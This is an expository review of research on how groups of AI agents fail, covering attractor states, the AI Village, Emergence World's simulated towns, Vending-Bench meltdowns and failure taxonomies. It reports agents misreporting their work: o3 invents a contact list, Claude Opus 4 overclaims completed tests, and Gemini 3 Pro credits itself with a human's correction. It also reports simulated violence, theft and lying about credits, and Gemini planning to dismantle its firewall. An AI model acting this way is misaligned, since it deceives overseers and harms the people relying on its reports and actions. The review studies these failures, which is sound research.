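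Another model scored the replies for particular habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, and its partners began to do the same. GPT-4o mini was among the models that made their partners more flattering. Grok 4.1 kept disagreeing and held its position. A conversation can therefore settle into a stable pattern without becoming friendly, repetitive or senseless.

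### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known attractor is called "spiritual bliss". When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they tended to end in a kind of shared religious ecstasy. Anthropic discussed this in the model's 2025 system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model.

According to Ko and Geiping's summary of the finding, this drift happened in more than 90 percent of these conversations, in three phases. The copies first discussed philosophy, then thanked each other, and finally communicated mostly in symbols. A transcript in the online post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* ends with folded-hands emojis, "Namaste" and stage directions such as "Perfect stillness".

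This differs from the narrowing that Kong and colleagues found, because here the vocabulary shrinks too. The conversation first narrows in meaning and ends in nearly verbatim repetition.

Jake Eaton, who interviewed the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the drift as a feedback loop. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other just did. If every reply were 10 percent warmer than the last, the warmth would more than double in eight replies ($1.1^8 \approx 2.1$). Ko and Geiping note that the drift is still poorly understood.

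The Village's story from the same month had a similar tone, with a cosmos that pulses "as one shared heartbeat". Only one of its four authors was a Claude model, so other models may have the same tendency, but one science-fiction story is weak evidence.

Later Claude models seem to do this less. *Section 5*, an online summary of the welfare assessment for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), lists less spiritual behaviour among the improvements over Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This comes from an automated behavioural audit, so it doesn't directly show how often two copies left alone would still reach the state.

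### Agents that kept a culture going

A small experiment at the University of Bristol had a more encouraging result. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) ran groups of three agents for 100 cycles and told them only to be curious and creative, to explore and to play. The groups combined Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and half the groups also included Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. They could send messages and save text in a shared store, but the software gradually scrambled the letters of older text and deleted it after about 16 cycles. An idea could last longer only if an agent read it and wrote it out again.

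Without being told to, the agents in all ten runs worked out filing systems, usually based on the cycle number in their prompt, and wrote between 75,000 and 149,000 words per run about invented worlds. Some names stayed in use for almost the whole run. The worlds differed a good deal. One group built its culture around types of number, and another made up terms from punctuation marks.

Jones and Hauert then compared how these texts return to earlier ideas with how novels do. The agents' texts repeated sequences of ideas more than the novels did, though the repeated sequences varied more in length. The agents' texts also kept a structure over more than 15 cycles, and shuffling the passages removed it.

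These results are evidence against the view that agents left to themselves must end in loops or gibberish. They are weaker evidence on whether the range of meanings narrows, because a group can keep using a name for 90 cycles by writing about the same thing in each one. Kong and colleagues measured the range of meanings the agents covered, while Jones and Hauert measured how long particular ideas lasted, so they could both be right.

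It isn't clear why these groups did so well. Jones and Hauert point out that they never ran a version without decay, so they can't say whether it helped. It may also have helped that each agent started a cycle by reading a small selection of notes rather than one long transcript. When the researchers asked the same models to write a book-length text in one go, the models stopped early or got stuck in loops.

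In *TerraLingua*, agents who had to find food on a grid extended and combined one another's texts over generations. These chains of texts stayed short when agents couldn't see finished texts. But the agents mostly made small variations, and most new texts scored zero for novelty compared with earlier ones in the same run.

### Do closed conversations predict open worlds?

Kong and colleagues limit their claims to conversations without outside input, and say that their experiments don't test whether groups of agents can make discoveries. Most agents in long simulations have a goal and do get outside input, such as a new screenshot when they click on something.

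Their own experiment was a poor imitation of real outside input. They inserted passages unrelated to the conversation, and after each one the agents returned to what they had been doing, which was a reasonable response to an irrelevant interruption. A failed test or a customer's email is different because it bears on the agent's task.

The Village's holiday better illustrates what outside input can add. In a brief Wikipedia hunt before the story, the agents found Australia's failed war on emus, a lone bust of Lenin in Antarctica and a talented parrot in a North Korean zoo. They then spent far longer reading mainly one another's sentences, and wrote about portals, lattices and fertile voids. They had internet access the whole time, so access to outside input isn't enough if agents don't use it.

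Input can also change what agents do without changing their ideas. When Binksmith asked the agents to choose a new goal, they soon moved on to the story and event that later led to the search for 93 contacts. But that story, "Resonance", was about a "Resonance Cartographer" in a city with "Prismatic Governance", a phrase from the holiday story.

Narrowing may not be a failure for agents with a job to do. A team repairing a program should keep talking about the program, even though it would score badly on measures of diversity. Narrowing does harm when a group needs new ideas or needs to notice that its current one isn't working.

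The closed experiments are therefore most relevant when agents mainly read one another, as they do in long meetings and waiting loops. Researchers could test this with the Village's public record. If outside input keeps a conversation varied, the Vendi score of the agents' chat should be higher on days when they dealt with many websites and people than on days when they mostly talked among themselves.

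## Whose failure it is: the model's, the group's or the software's

Some failures that look like group failures can also happen to a model working alone. When Kong and colleagues had a single model write to itself, its range of meanings levelled off much as it did with three agents. Nobody has published a comparison like this for most of the failures in the AI Village and Emergence World, so their cause could be the model, the other agents or the software that controls what each agent reads and can do.

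### Three reruns

The obvious way to find out is to run the simulation again with one thing changed:

- **Alone:** the same model gets the same task and software, but no other agents.
- **With other companions:** the same model works with agents that run on different models.
- **With a different scaffold:** the same agents get different tools, prompts, memory or rules for taking turns.

What happens to the failure in each rerun shows what kind it is.

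| Kind of failure | Alone | With other companions | With a different scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model error | Remains | Remains | Disappears if the new software avoids the model's weakness |
| Spread error | Remains only in the agent that started it | Others don't make it if that agent is absent | May disappear, for instance if agents can check claims easily |
| Group-only failure | Disappears | May become more or less common | May disappear |
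| Software fault | Remains | Remains, and affects other models too | Disappears |

The search for 93 contacts was probably an error that spread from o3 to the other three agents. o3 often invented data, and the others had no reason to look for this list until o3 mentioned it. The deadlocks among dining philosophers could only happen in a group, since a philosopher alone at the table can always pick up both forks. Much of the missed testing in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues also arose only in the group, since a single agent running on the same model did better than a team.

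A group of agents should be compared with the same number of agents working separately. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of making some mistake, a group of ten has a 40 percent chance that at least one member makes it ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$), even if the agents never communicate.

One solo rerun is rarely enough to show whether the group caused a failure. If the failure occurs in 30 percent of group runs, a single solo run without it means little, because 70 percent of the group runs were also free of it. It takes nine solo runs without the failure to make a true solo rate of 30 percent unlikely ($0.7^9 \approx 0.04$). Nine runs take little compute for a five-minute debate but a great deal for a 15-day town simulation.

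Sometimes more than one change removes the failure. If an agent misclicks on small buttons, either a model with better vision or a page with larger buttons would fix it. The misclick then has two causes, and there is no point in asking which is really to blame. The reruns are still useful because they show which changes would work.

### The agent that thought it was trapped

In the summer of 2025, the Village's agents competed to sell merchandise online. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126. According to Tekofsky, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not list a product for most of two weeks because it kept misclicking.

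Gemini recorded the misclicks in its memory as software faults and came to believe it was trapped. On 9 July it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on the publishing site Telegraph. In *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, Carrigan (2026) quotes the message, in which Gemini blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and denied that its strategy or effort was at fault. The organisers fixed its computer and talked with it until it seemed better.

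The misclicks came from a poor match between model and software. The other agents used the same kind of computer and managed to sell things, so the software didn't make the task impossible. But an agent that works only through typed commands, as DeepSeek-V3.2 later did in the Village, can't misclick. Tekofsky expects agents that struggle with a graphical screen to do better without one. In a note to Gemini's own account of the competition, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the editor attributes most of the bugs to Gemini's mistakes but acknowledges one real fault in the software that ran its terminal.

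Gemini's belief that its environment was broken is harder to attribute, because it depended on what Gemini had already written down. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would develop the same belief. Testing this would require rerunning the same model with an empty memory, preferably several times. If most fresh copies developed the belief, the model would be prone to it. If hardly any did, an unlucky run of early misclicks would be a better explanation.

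The closest thing to a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro is Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that joined the Village with its own memory. Tekofsky reports that it keeps going through setbacks without expressing distress. But Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, report that it treats ordinary tasks as military operations and the Village as an enemy that adapts to resist it. The two models may share this tendency, but Gemini 3 Pro also worked alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its messages, so it could have picked up the idea from them.

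By 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief had grown, and it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which it claimed to have proof that an intelligent adversary was working through its computer. On 22 June Tekofsky gave all the agents a new goal of helping Gemini. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes the conversation that followed. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 suggested that Gemini might be mistaken. Gemini had decided to dismantle its firewall, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it not to. It then proposed proving its case with Firestarter, a network tool abandoned in 2005, and the others talked it out of that too. After this nine-minute conversation, Gemini found that everything worked.

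AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) adds that Gemini formally retracted its theory after its own basic network checks contradicted it. The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

However, Gemini went on misclicking. According to AI Village, it accepted the group's goals again but was no better at achieving them, and it now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. The other agents could change its explanation for its failures much more easily than they could stop the failures. This suggests that its belief in an adversary, which had come from the misclicks, wasn't causing them.

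Several of these companions had worked beside Gemini for months without talking it out of anything. They succeeded once an organiser made it their job, much as a coder in the sepsis experiment caught more problems after being appointed safety lead.

Some of Gemini's later notes are more self-critical. An entry on AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page describes four failed attempts in a row to add code to a shared project and attributes them to "my initial overconfidence".

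### How the doubts spread

Gemini's reports also led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how the Claude agents, usually the steadiest in the Village, were persuaded by confident-sounding technical names such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization". Some stopped attempting tasks they could do. At one point the agents wrongly believed that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months.

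Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human to try to reproduce the reported bugs. The human couldn't, and the evidence suggested that the agents had made the errors themselves. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bug reports itself, leaving out that Binksmith had already told the agents the reports were wrong.

This looks like a spread error, but there is no run of the same Claude agents without any Gemini model to compare it with. The Claude agents also misclick, and might have invented a few bugs without Gemini's influence. Kozobarich and Horwitz are outside observers who describe their article as far from rigorous, and they don't count how often each agent reported bugs before and after reading Gemini's messages. Someone could make that count from the Village's public record.

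An error spreads only if one agent introduces it and others accept it. The agents other than Gemini had already accepted o3's contact list, so removing Gemini would leave them just as likely to accept another agent's confident claims.

### One agent, left alone for a long time

Single agents can break down in equally strange ways. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had a language model run a simulated vending machine business. The agent ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2. It worked alone except for a helper agent that did physical jobs such as restocking. Each step was easy, but a full run lasted months of simulated time.

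Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model tested had runs that went wrong. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot about orders. Others fell into what Backlund and Petersson call "meltdown" loops and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed its stock had arrived when it hadn't. After failing to restock the machine, it decided the business had closed, and when it kept being charged a $2 fee, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI.

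This closely resembles Gemini's summer. A small practical error led to a false explanation, and the agent interpreted later events to fit it. Claude had no group to encourage it, so this kind of breakdown doesn't require a group. The breakdowns also showed no clear link to when the model's context window filled up, which counts against the simplest explanation, that agents fail once they can no longer see their early history.

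Newer models are much better at this job. Andon Labs later released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. An occasional run may still have been disastrous, but averages this high would be hard to reach if agents still broke down often.

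This improvement makes it easier to tell whether the group caused a failure. Many of the failures from 2025 involved models that also broke down when working alone. If a failure persists in groups after single agents have stopped showing it, the group is a much more likely cause.

### What company costs and what it adds

Tekofsky reports that AI Digest ran a few experiments in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone. These lone agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village.

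This suggests that working in a group did little overall harm, but it is a poor result for the group, because ten agents use roughly ten times as much computing as one and could in principle divide up the work. Either the extra agents contributed very little, or they contributed a good deal and lost it again through distractions and false beliefs. Tekofsky gives some support to the second explanation, because she thinks the best agents may be more capable alone, without weaker agents to derail them. She doesn't say which goals or models the experiments covered, so it is unclear whether the comparison would hold for a job that divides easily.

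The group helped in the Village's games week, which is a better-documented comparison. The agents competed to win as many games as they could. They announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the goal without letting agents share information, each one stuck with the first game it tried.

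Getting stuck on a poor game was therefore a failure that appeared when agents worked separately and disappeared when they could talk. The cure was copying, which is also how the contact list and Gemini's bugs spread. Copying helped in the games because the claim "I am winning at this one" was usually true and an agent could test it by playing. It did harm when the claim was false and the agents couldn't easily tell. (Copying also rather spoiled the competition, as Tekofsky points out.)

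The arrangement of a group can matter as well as its size. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated probabilities for prediction markets. When they criticised one another's answers, a correct minority view could disappear. When they worked in sequence, later agents could turn weak evidence into a confident forecast because nobody had checked it. When they had to reach a consensus, they could settle near the midpoint. Each example is a single case study, but they suggest that a designer could partly predict a group's errors from its rules.

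### The mixed town

Emergence World varied the agents' companions on a larger scale. Its mixed town had three Grok agents, three Gemini, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents committed violence, theft or arson, as a share of all their actions.

| Model | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
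| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

In the mixed town, the three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the Grok town's average rate, they would have committed about 105. One agent, Blackbox, committed nine of the 10, and its rate of 1.4 percent was still less than a third of that average. The agents' roles don't seem to explain the drop. The risk researcher, for example, had a rate of 3.6 percent as a Grok agent in the Grok town and 0.07 percent as a Claude agent in the mixed one.

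Akkil and colleagues call this "normative suppression", meaning that the Grok agents adopted the better behaviour of those around them. A simpler explanation is that the Grok agents had less to retaliate against than in the Grok town, where the violence began with an exchange of punches. A Grok agent that punches a Claude agent is much less likely to start a feud, even if it has absorbed no norms. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking the logs for how many of the punches in each town were replies to an earlier attack.

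The two towns also lasted for different lengths of time. The Grok town died out in about four days, while the mixed town ran for 15 days, during which crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. If agents are most violent early on, a longer run will have a lower average crime rate, so it would be fairer to compare only the first four days.

The evidence that badly behaved neighbours make well-behaved agents worse is much weaker. Akkil and colleagues cite the rise in Claude's rate from zero as evidence that the effect runs in both directions. But all three of Claude's violations came from one agent, Kade, and the other Claude agent committed none. GPT-5-mini's increase rests on five violations. Differences between individual agents can easily exceed changes of this size. Among the Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora's rate was 7.8 percent and Anchor's was 0.6 percent, although they ran on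 the same model and had the same neighbours.

Akkil and colleagues also describe the neighbours inconsistently. They attribute Grok's good behaviour to a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere praise the Claude agents for continuing to work amid a "high-violation majority". Flora and Mira committed 91 percent of the violations, so most of the agents were peaceful.

In their own town, the ten Claude agents told 18 confirmed lies about having no credits. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, none by the two Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues take this to mean that honesty, like violence, depends on the model. But if those two agents had lied as often as the ones in the Claude town, they would have told three or four lies between them. The numbers are small and the search for lies missed some, but if anything they suggest that Claude's honesty depended on which other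 agents were in the town.

The mixed town could also have helped to explain why every agent in the GPT-5-mini town died. If its two GPT-5-mini agents, Horizon and Spark, learned to earn credits from their neighbours, that would suggest the group was partly responsible for the original failure, whereas the model would be the more likely cause if they ran out of energy on the same schedule as before. Only three of the mixed town's ten agents survived, and Akkil and colleagues don't list the survivors by model. Even with that list, the evidence would come from only two agents in one run.

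### Fourteen ways for a task team to fail

Task teams offer far more runs to compare. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of teams that wrote programs, solved mathematics problems or did general office tasks. The teams used seven existing software frameworks, with failure rates from 41 to 86.7 percent. Six experts read an initial set of 150 records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the problems into 14 failure modes.

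| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
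| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one example of withheld information, an agent that handled a phone app knew the required format for usernames but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and kept failing to log in.

To see whether the definitions were clear, three experts labelled the same 15 records independently, in three rounds of five. They discussed their disagreements after each round and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa,

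$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two raters agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. A score of 0.88 is high, but it comes from few records and from people who had helped to write the definitions.

A language model, OpenAI's o1, then labelled the full collection. It agreed with the experts on 94 percent of labels, for a kappa of 0.77, which corresponds to about 74 percent agreement by chance. Chance agreement is that high because most failure modes are absent from most records. The model missed 23 percent of the failures that experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was wrong. The percentages in the table are therefore approximate.

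The categories also can't replace the three reruns, because Cemri and colleagues looked at where a failure appeared in a team's record and didn't rerun each task with a single agent. Only two modes, ignoring another agent and withholding information from one, need a second agent by definition, and together they account for less than 3 percent of the failures. The largest mode under misalignment between agents is acting against one's own reasoning, which an agent can do alone. Many of these failures may still have been more common in teams, but the figures don't show whether they were.

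Cemri and colleagues tested changes to ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. Its product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4-percentage-point rise in the success rate. Adding a check on whether the finished program met its overall purpose raised the rate by 15.6 points. The model, GPT-4o, stayed the same, so the original software was responsible for at least some of the failures.

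They conjecture that better models won't be enough to solve the problem. But in their own data the model also matters, even for failures they attribute to design. In the MetaGPT framework, teams using GPT-4o had 39 percent fewer system-design failures than teams using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A design that works with one model may therefore work poorly with another.

*MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework that begins by asking a model to list a set number of team members in an exact format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, formatting mistakes accounted for about 22 to 57 percent of failures, depending on the type of question. The model may have been able to answer the question, but the software couldn't read its list. A stronger model or a program that accepted looser formatting would have fixed that.

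All the models in Cemri and colleagues' collection are old by the standards of late 2026, but later researchers have applied the same 14 failure modes to newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in well over half of both the successful and the failed records from Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating steps, the most common failure mode in the original table, may therefore often be harmless, since the agent may simply be exploring. Incorrect checking was a much better sign of trouble, appearing in 66 percent of that model's failed records and 14 percent of its successful ones.

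*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that failure modes depend on how agents share information. It reports that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps require a shared process, and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. That seems too strong, at least for repeated steps, because every agent in the Village has its own context and Gemini 2.5 Pro still announced every 45 seconds that it was waiting.

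A failure that is rare in short tasks can still be important in a long run. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* sorted 3,211 failed records into 26 detailed types, and sycophancy was among the rarest. In the Village, agents that agreed too readily lost days to a list that didn't exist. When a team finishes in minutes, a false claim has little time to get into every agent's notes.

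Automatic labelling also has limits. *MAESTRO* (2026) compared several language models as judges of the same failed runs and found that they could disagree about the detailed cause. Many of these runs had finished without an error message, so the judges had only the final answer and the correct one to go on. Since judges can disagree about why a short task failed, their verdicts on a 15-day simulation of a town deserve even less trust. Rerunning the task is slower, but the result doesn't depend on a judge's interpretation.

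### A finding about societies, or about the model?

Some researchers build simulated societies to learn about human ones, and the source of a failure determines whether they can learn anything from it. If a simulated town slides into violence, the cause may be that cooperation is fragile, or it may be a habit of the model running the agents, such as Grok 4.1 Fast.

Emergence World's results suggest that the model is the source of failure, because five towns with the same rules and roles turned out very differently depending on which models ran the agents. Akkil and colleagues designed the experiment to compare models, so this isn't a flaw in it. But anyone who had run only the Grok town could have mistaken its collapse for evidence about how people behave.

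Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, divide the difficulties in a similar way to the three reruns. Usage problems, such as careless prompts or too many possible actions, come from the design, and researchers can fix them. Boundary problems come from the language models. They worry most that models behave like an "average persona". In a game where players choose numbers, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people, 33, 50 and 66, but chose others much less often.

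An average like this can be accurate and still ruin a simulation, because fashions, riots and political movements often start with a few unusual people, and a town of average residents has none. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found that most compared their agents with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that checked found that the agents varied less.

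#### Agents that don't stay in character

Researchers usually vary the agents by giving each a persona, such as a cautious farmer or an ambitious student. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that these personas can drift during a long run. Selective retrieval and memory summaries can change an agent's goals and identity without any cause in the simulated world. Agents may also slide back toward the model's usual polite manner.

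Suppose the cautious farmer supports a risky new crop by day ten. A neighbour may have persuaded him, which would be a social process worth studying, or the model may have gradually stopped playing a cautious farmer. Both would look the same in the village's voting record. If many agents drifted out of character in this way, the village would appear to reach a consensus.

Real people change their minds, so making the personas more rigid solves only part of the problem. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, point out that a long simulation needs agents that keep their roles but also develop in believable ways. They imagine an enthusiast telling a traditionalist called Stony that Stony has already seen a new product work. He hasn't, but a language model playing him may accept the false memory and buy the product.

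#### Nothing to adjust

Zeng and colleagues' main example is the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. If $F(t)$ is the share of people who have adopted it by time $t$, the share who adopt it next is

$$f(t) = \bigl[p + q\,F(t)\bigr]\bigl[1 - F(t)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ the influence of people who already have the product. With $p = 0.01$, $q = 0.15$ and 40 percent of people already on board, another 4.2 percent adopt it in the next step. Doubling $q$ raises this to 7.8 percent. A researcher can change one number and see what word of mouth does.

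Zeng and colleagues then consider replacing the equation with 100 language-model agents. A researcher would no longer have a $q$ to double. They could tell the agents to listen more to their friends, but the new wording might also make the agents more talkative or agreeable. The agents might chat about the weather or never finish a conversation, so the researcher has to limit their turns and keep them on the subject. If the prompt tells the agents to buy once enough friends have bought, the outcome is clear again, but the conversations no longer serve any purpose.

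This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often these problems spoil real studies. Researchers can also control some conditions precisely in a language-model simulation, such as who may talk to whom or how much food there is. TerraLingua changed several such conditions one at a time. The objection applies mainly to an agent's internal states, which are often the most important variables in a social theory.

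#### Results that nothing can contradict

Taillandier and colleagues add that using a language model makes a theory hard to prove wrong. In a traditional simulation, researchers write down the rule each agent follows and can reject it if it produces the wrong pattern. In a language model, the rule is implicit in billions of parameters. The simulation may match real data for the wrong reasons, and the agents' fluent explanations make it easy to mistake those reasons for the right ones. If the results don't match, researchers can always blame the prompt instead of the theory.

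They suggest some minimum conditions for using these simulations even to explore ideas. The broad pattern should hold across repeated runs, reworded prompts and a change of language model, and outside data should be able to contradict it. They also propose testing whether interaction matters by replacing the agents with simple ones that never interact but make each choice as often, overall, as the originals did. If the society turns out the same, the conversations probably contributed nothing to the result.

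This test can be applied to the Claude town, where agents voted in favour 98 percent of the time and cast about six votes per proposal. If simple agents voted yes at random 98 percent of the time, on average fewer than one of the 58 proposals would miss the 70 percent threshold. The high pass rate is therefore no evidence of careful deliberation. But it doesn't rule deliberation out, because the test takes the 98 percent figure as given, and conversation may have made the agents so favourable. It would be more revealing to check whether the few votes against were concentrated on the same proposals, as they would be if agents had discussed their objections. Taillandier and colleagues have proposed the test but haven't yet run it.

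#### The case for letting things go wrong

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, welcome unpredictability in these simulations. They argue that failures often expose hidden assumptions in a design, and that researchers should investigate them before trying to suppress them. Invented facts can show that agents have no good way to check their surroundings, and memory failures can show that a design relied on too short a context. Real societies also change in ways that nobody planned, so a simulation with fixed tasks and predictable agents leaves out much of what makes societies interesting.

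Some failures exposed an assumption. The bathroom mix-ups in Smallville showed that a description was missing, and the mixed town's preparations for Lux showed that the town hall could mark a proposal as implemented when nothing had happened.

But these discoveries are about software. They can help a designer build a better town but don't tell a sociologist anything about bathrooms or immigration. After a surprising run, researchers also have to rerun the simulation to find out which assumption failed. Another risk is that they treat every outcome as a success. If an orderly town shows that institutions can emerge and a disorderly one reveals hidden assumptions, no result could count against the method.

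Critics of these simulations still see uses for them. Zeng and colleagues think language-model agents suit role play and other settings where the wording of a conversation matters. Taillandier and colleagues see value in games, teaching and the search for hypotheses, but not in precise forecasts. Wu and colleagues would limit claims to broad group patterns when the agents vary too little. They note that some patterns hardly depend on realistic individuals, such as the neighbourhood segregation in Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, which arises from very simple rules.

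Grok's better behaviour in the mixed town could suggest such a hypothesis, that aggressive individuals cause less trouble when few of their neighbours retaliate. To take it seriously, researchers would first need to see the same improvement in repeated runs, with the rules reworded and with other aggressive models in Grok's place. They would then have to look for the same effect in people.

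## What detects, prevents or ends these failures

People who run a group of agents can watch for failures, step in once they start, or set up the group so that they are less likely. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from anecdotes in which somebody tried something and the group recovered. Some comes from comparisons of two arrangements that usually differ in several ways at once. Only a few remedies have support from experiments.

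### A minimal stall detector

A stall detector has to track both activity and results. A simple one could work like this:

1. Choose a number that the agents' work should change and that software can read without asking them, such as donations received or tests passed.
2. Choose a window, for example two hours.
3. At the end of each window, count the agents' actions and check whether the number has changed.
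4. If the agents did almost nothing, nudge them. If they did a lot and the number moved, leave them alone. If they did a lot and it didn't move, raise an alarm.
5. After an alarm, compare recent messages to find repetition, as Maiti and colleagues did, and check whether the agents keep mentioning the same expected event, which suggests a waiting loop.
6. Change something. Give the task to another agent, try another approach, call a human or end the run.

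Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, included a similar rule in about 60,000 simulated sales conversations. A sales agent tried to persuade a second agent, which played a visitor to a financial website, to contact an adviser. The visitor rated its resistance from 1 to 5 each turn. If the score stayed the same for three turns, the software switched the sales agent to another approach or ended the conversation. The full system achieved what the researchers call high-intent contact in 78.1 percent of cases, compared with 46.1 percent for an agent guided only by a prompt.

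The experiment didn't test the three-turn rule separately. The full system also picked a sales approach to suit each visitor and limited which resistance scores the visitor could report, even though a drop in that score was part of the definition of success.

### False alarms and missed stalls

Slow progress can look like a stall. Suppose a healthy group completes a step at random moments, on average $\lambda$ times an hour. The chance that it completes none in a window of $w$ hours is

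$$P(\text{false alarm}) = e^{-\lambda w}.$$

If the group finishes something every five hours on average, a two-hour window gives a false alarm 67 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent takes a 15-hour window. But the AI Village's search for 93 contacts lasted about eight hours, so a window that long would have missed it. Smaller milestones work better than longer windows because the group finishes them more often, which makes $\lambda$ larger.

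Real runs can be just as uneven. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Lin, at the coding company Cursor, had groups of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual and graded their work with a test suite they didn't know about. Some groups built broad foundations first and scored low for hours before their scores jumped. Others scored well early, then levelled off while they filled in the rest. An alarm based on the test score would have gone off in both cases, although every group using Cursor's newer software eventually passed the whole suite.

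Busy repetition can make a failing run look productive. With the model Grok 4.5, Cursor's older software produced 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in about two hours, roughly 70 times the newer software's pace. A detector that counted commits as progress would have rated this the better run. But the run also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents' changes to the same file clash. One file, edited by 1,173 agents, had 7,771 conflicts. Lin paused the run because the conflicts were accelerating.

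### Early signs

Trouble sometimes shows very early. The Grok agents in Emergence World began fighting within hours. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a three-hour Minecraft run in which 50 agents, all using GPT-6.1 Sol, had the goal "Build a thriving civilization". They cut down nearly every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. Twenty-two agents died on the first night, and only 12 more died during the rest of the run.

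An agent that died came back to life and lost only the gear it was carrying. But the agents became steadily more cautious and spent the run in crowded shelters, rationing food. They kept a ledger, issued permits and sent about 5,900 messages. After the third night their leader, Ada, told them to stop optional building and distant scouting, and to "idle in lit closed shelters" until she had short tasks for them.

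A detector that tracked deaths would have shown an improvement after the first night. Tracking food or new buildings would have been more useful, but the goal doesn't define a thriving civilization, so somebody would have had to choose the measure in advance. This single run also can't show how often groups recover from a bad first night.

### Nudges and reminders

The evidence for automatic nudges is anecdotal. In the Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went back to work after repeated nudges. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked on a mathematical proof for 28.7 hours. Software sent the lead agent 19 reminders, about one every hour and a half, that gave the time remaining and encouraged it to keep going. The team finished, but it might have done so without the reminders.

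Agents can also coach one another. In the week of 29 September 2025, the Village's goal was for the agents to give each other therapy for their recurring problems. According to a model-written summary by AI Digest, they wrote a Mutual-Aid Playbook and coached each other out of loops and "sunk cost traps", and Gemini managed more than 175 minutes of productive silence.

The effect doesn't seem to have lasted. The next week, the agents again mistook their own misclicks for faults in the platform. Later in October, they spent the whole last day of the poverty goal on a two-space indentation error. By January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was back in a waiting loop.

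Tekofsky reports that a later model, Gemini 3.1, noticed by itself that agents on a social network for AI agents were talking in circles, and listed in its memory the threads to avoid. This was sensible, but when the agent later shortened its memory, it kept the list but changed the reason for it to preventing "context collapse within the simulation".

### Human orders and removals

A human order can get agents to stop deliberating and act, but someone may still have to check their results. In July 2025 the Village's agents had to design a benchmark and test themselves on it. They spent two weeks on documentation until someone told them to start testing. Claude Opus 4 then claimed to have completed more than 50 tests, but Tekofsky found that it had done only a fraction of them.

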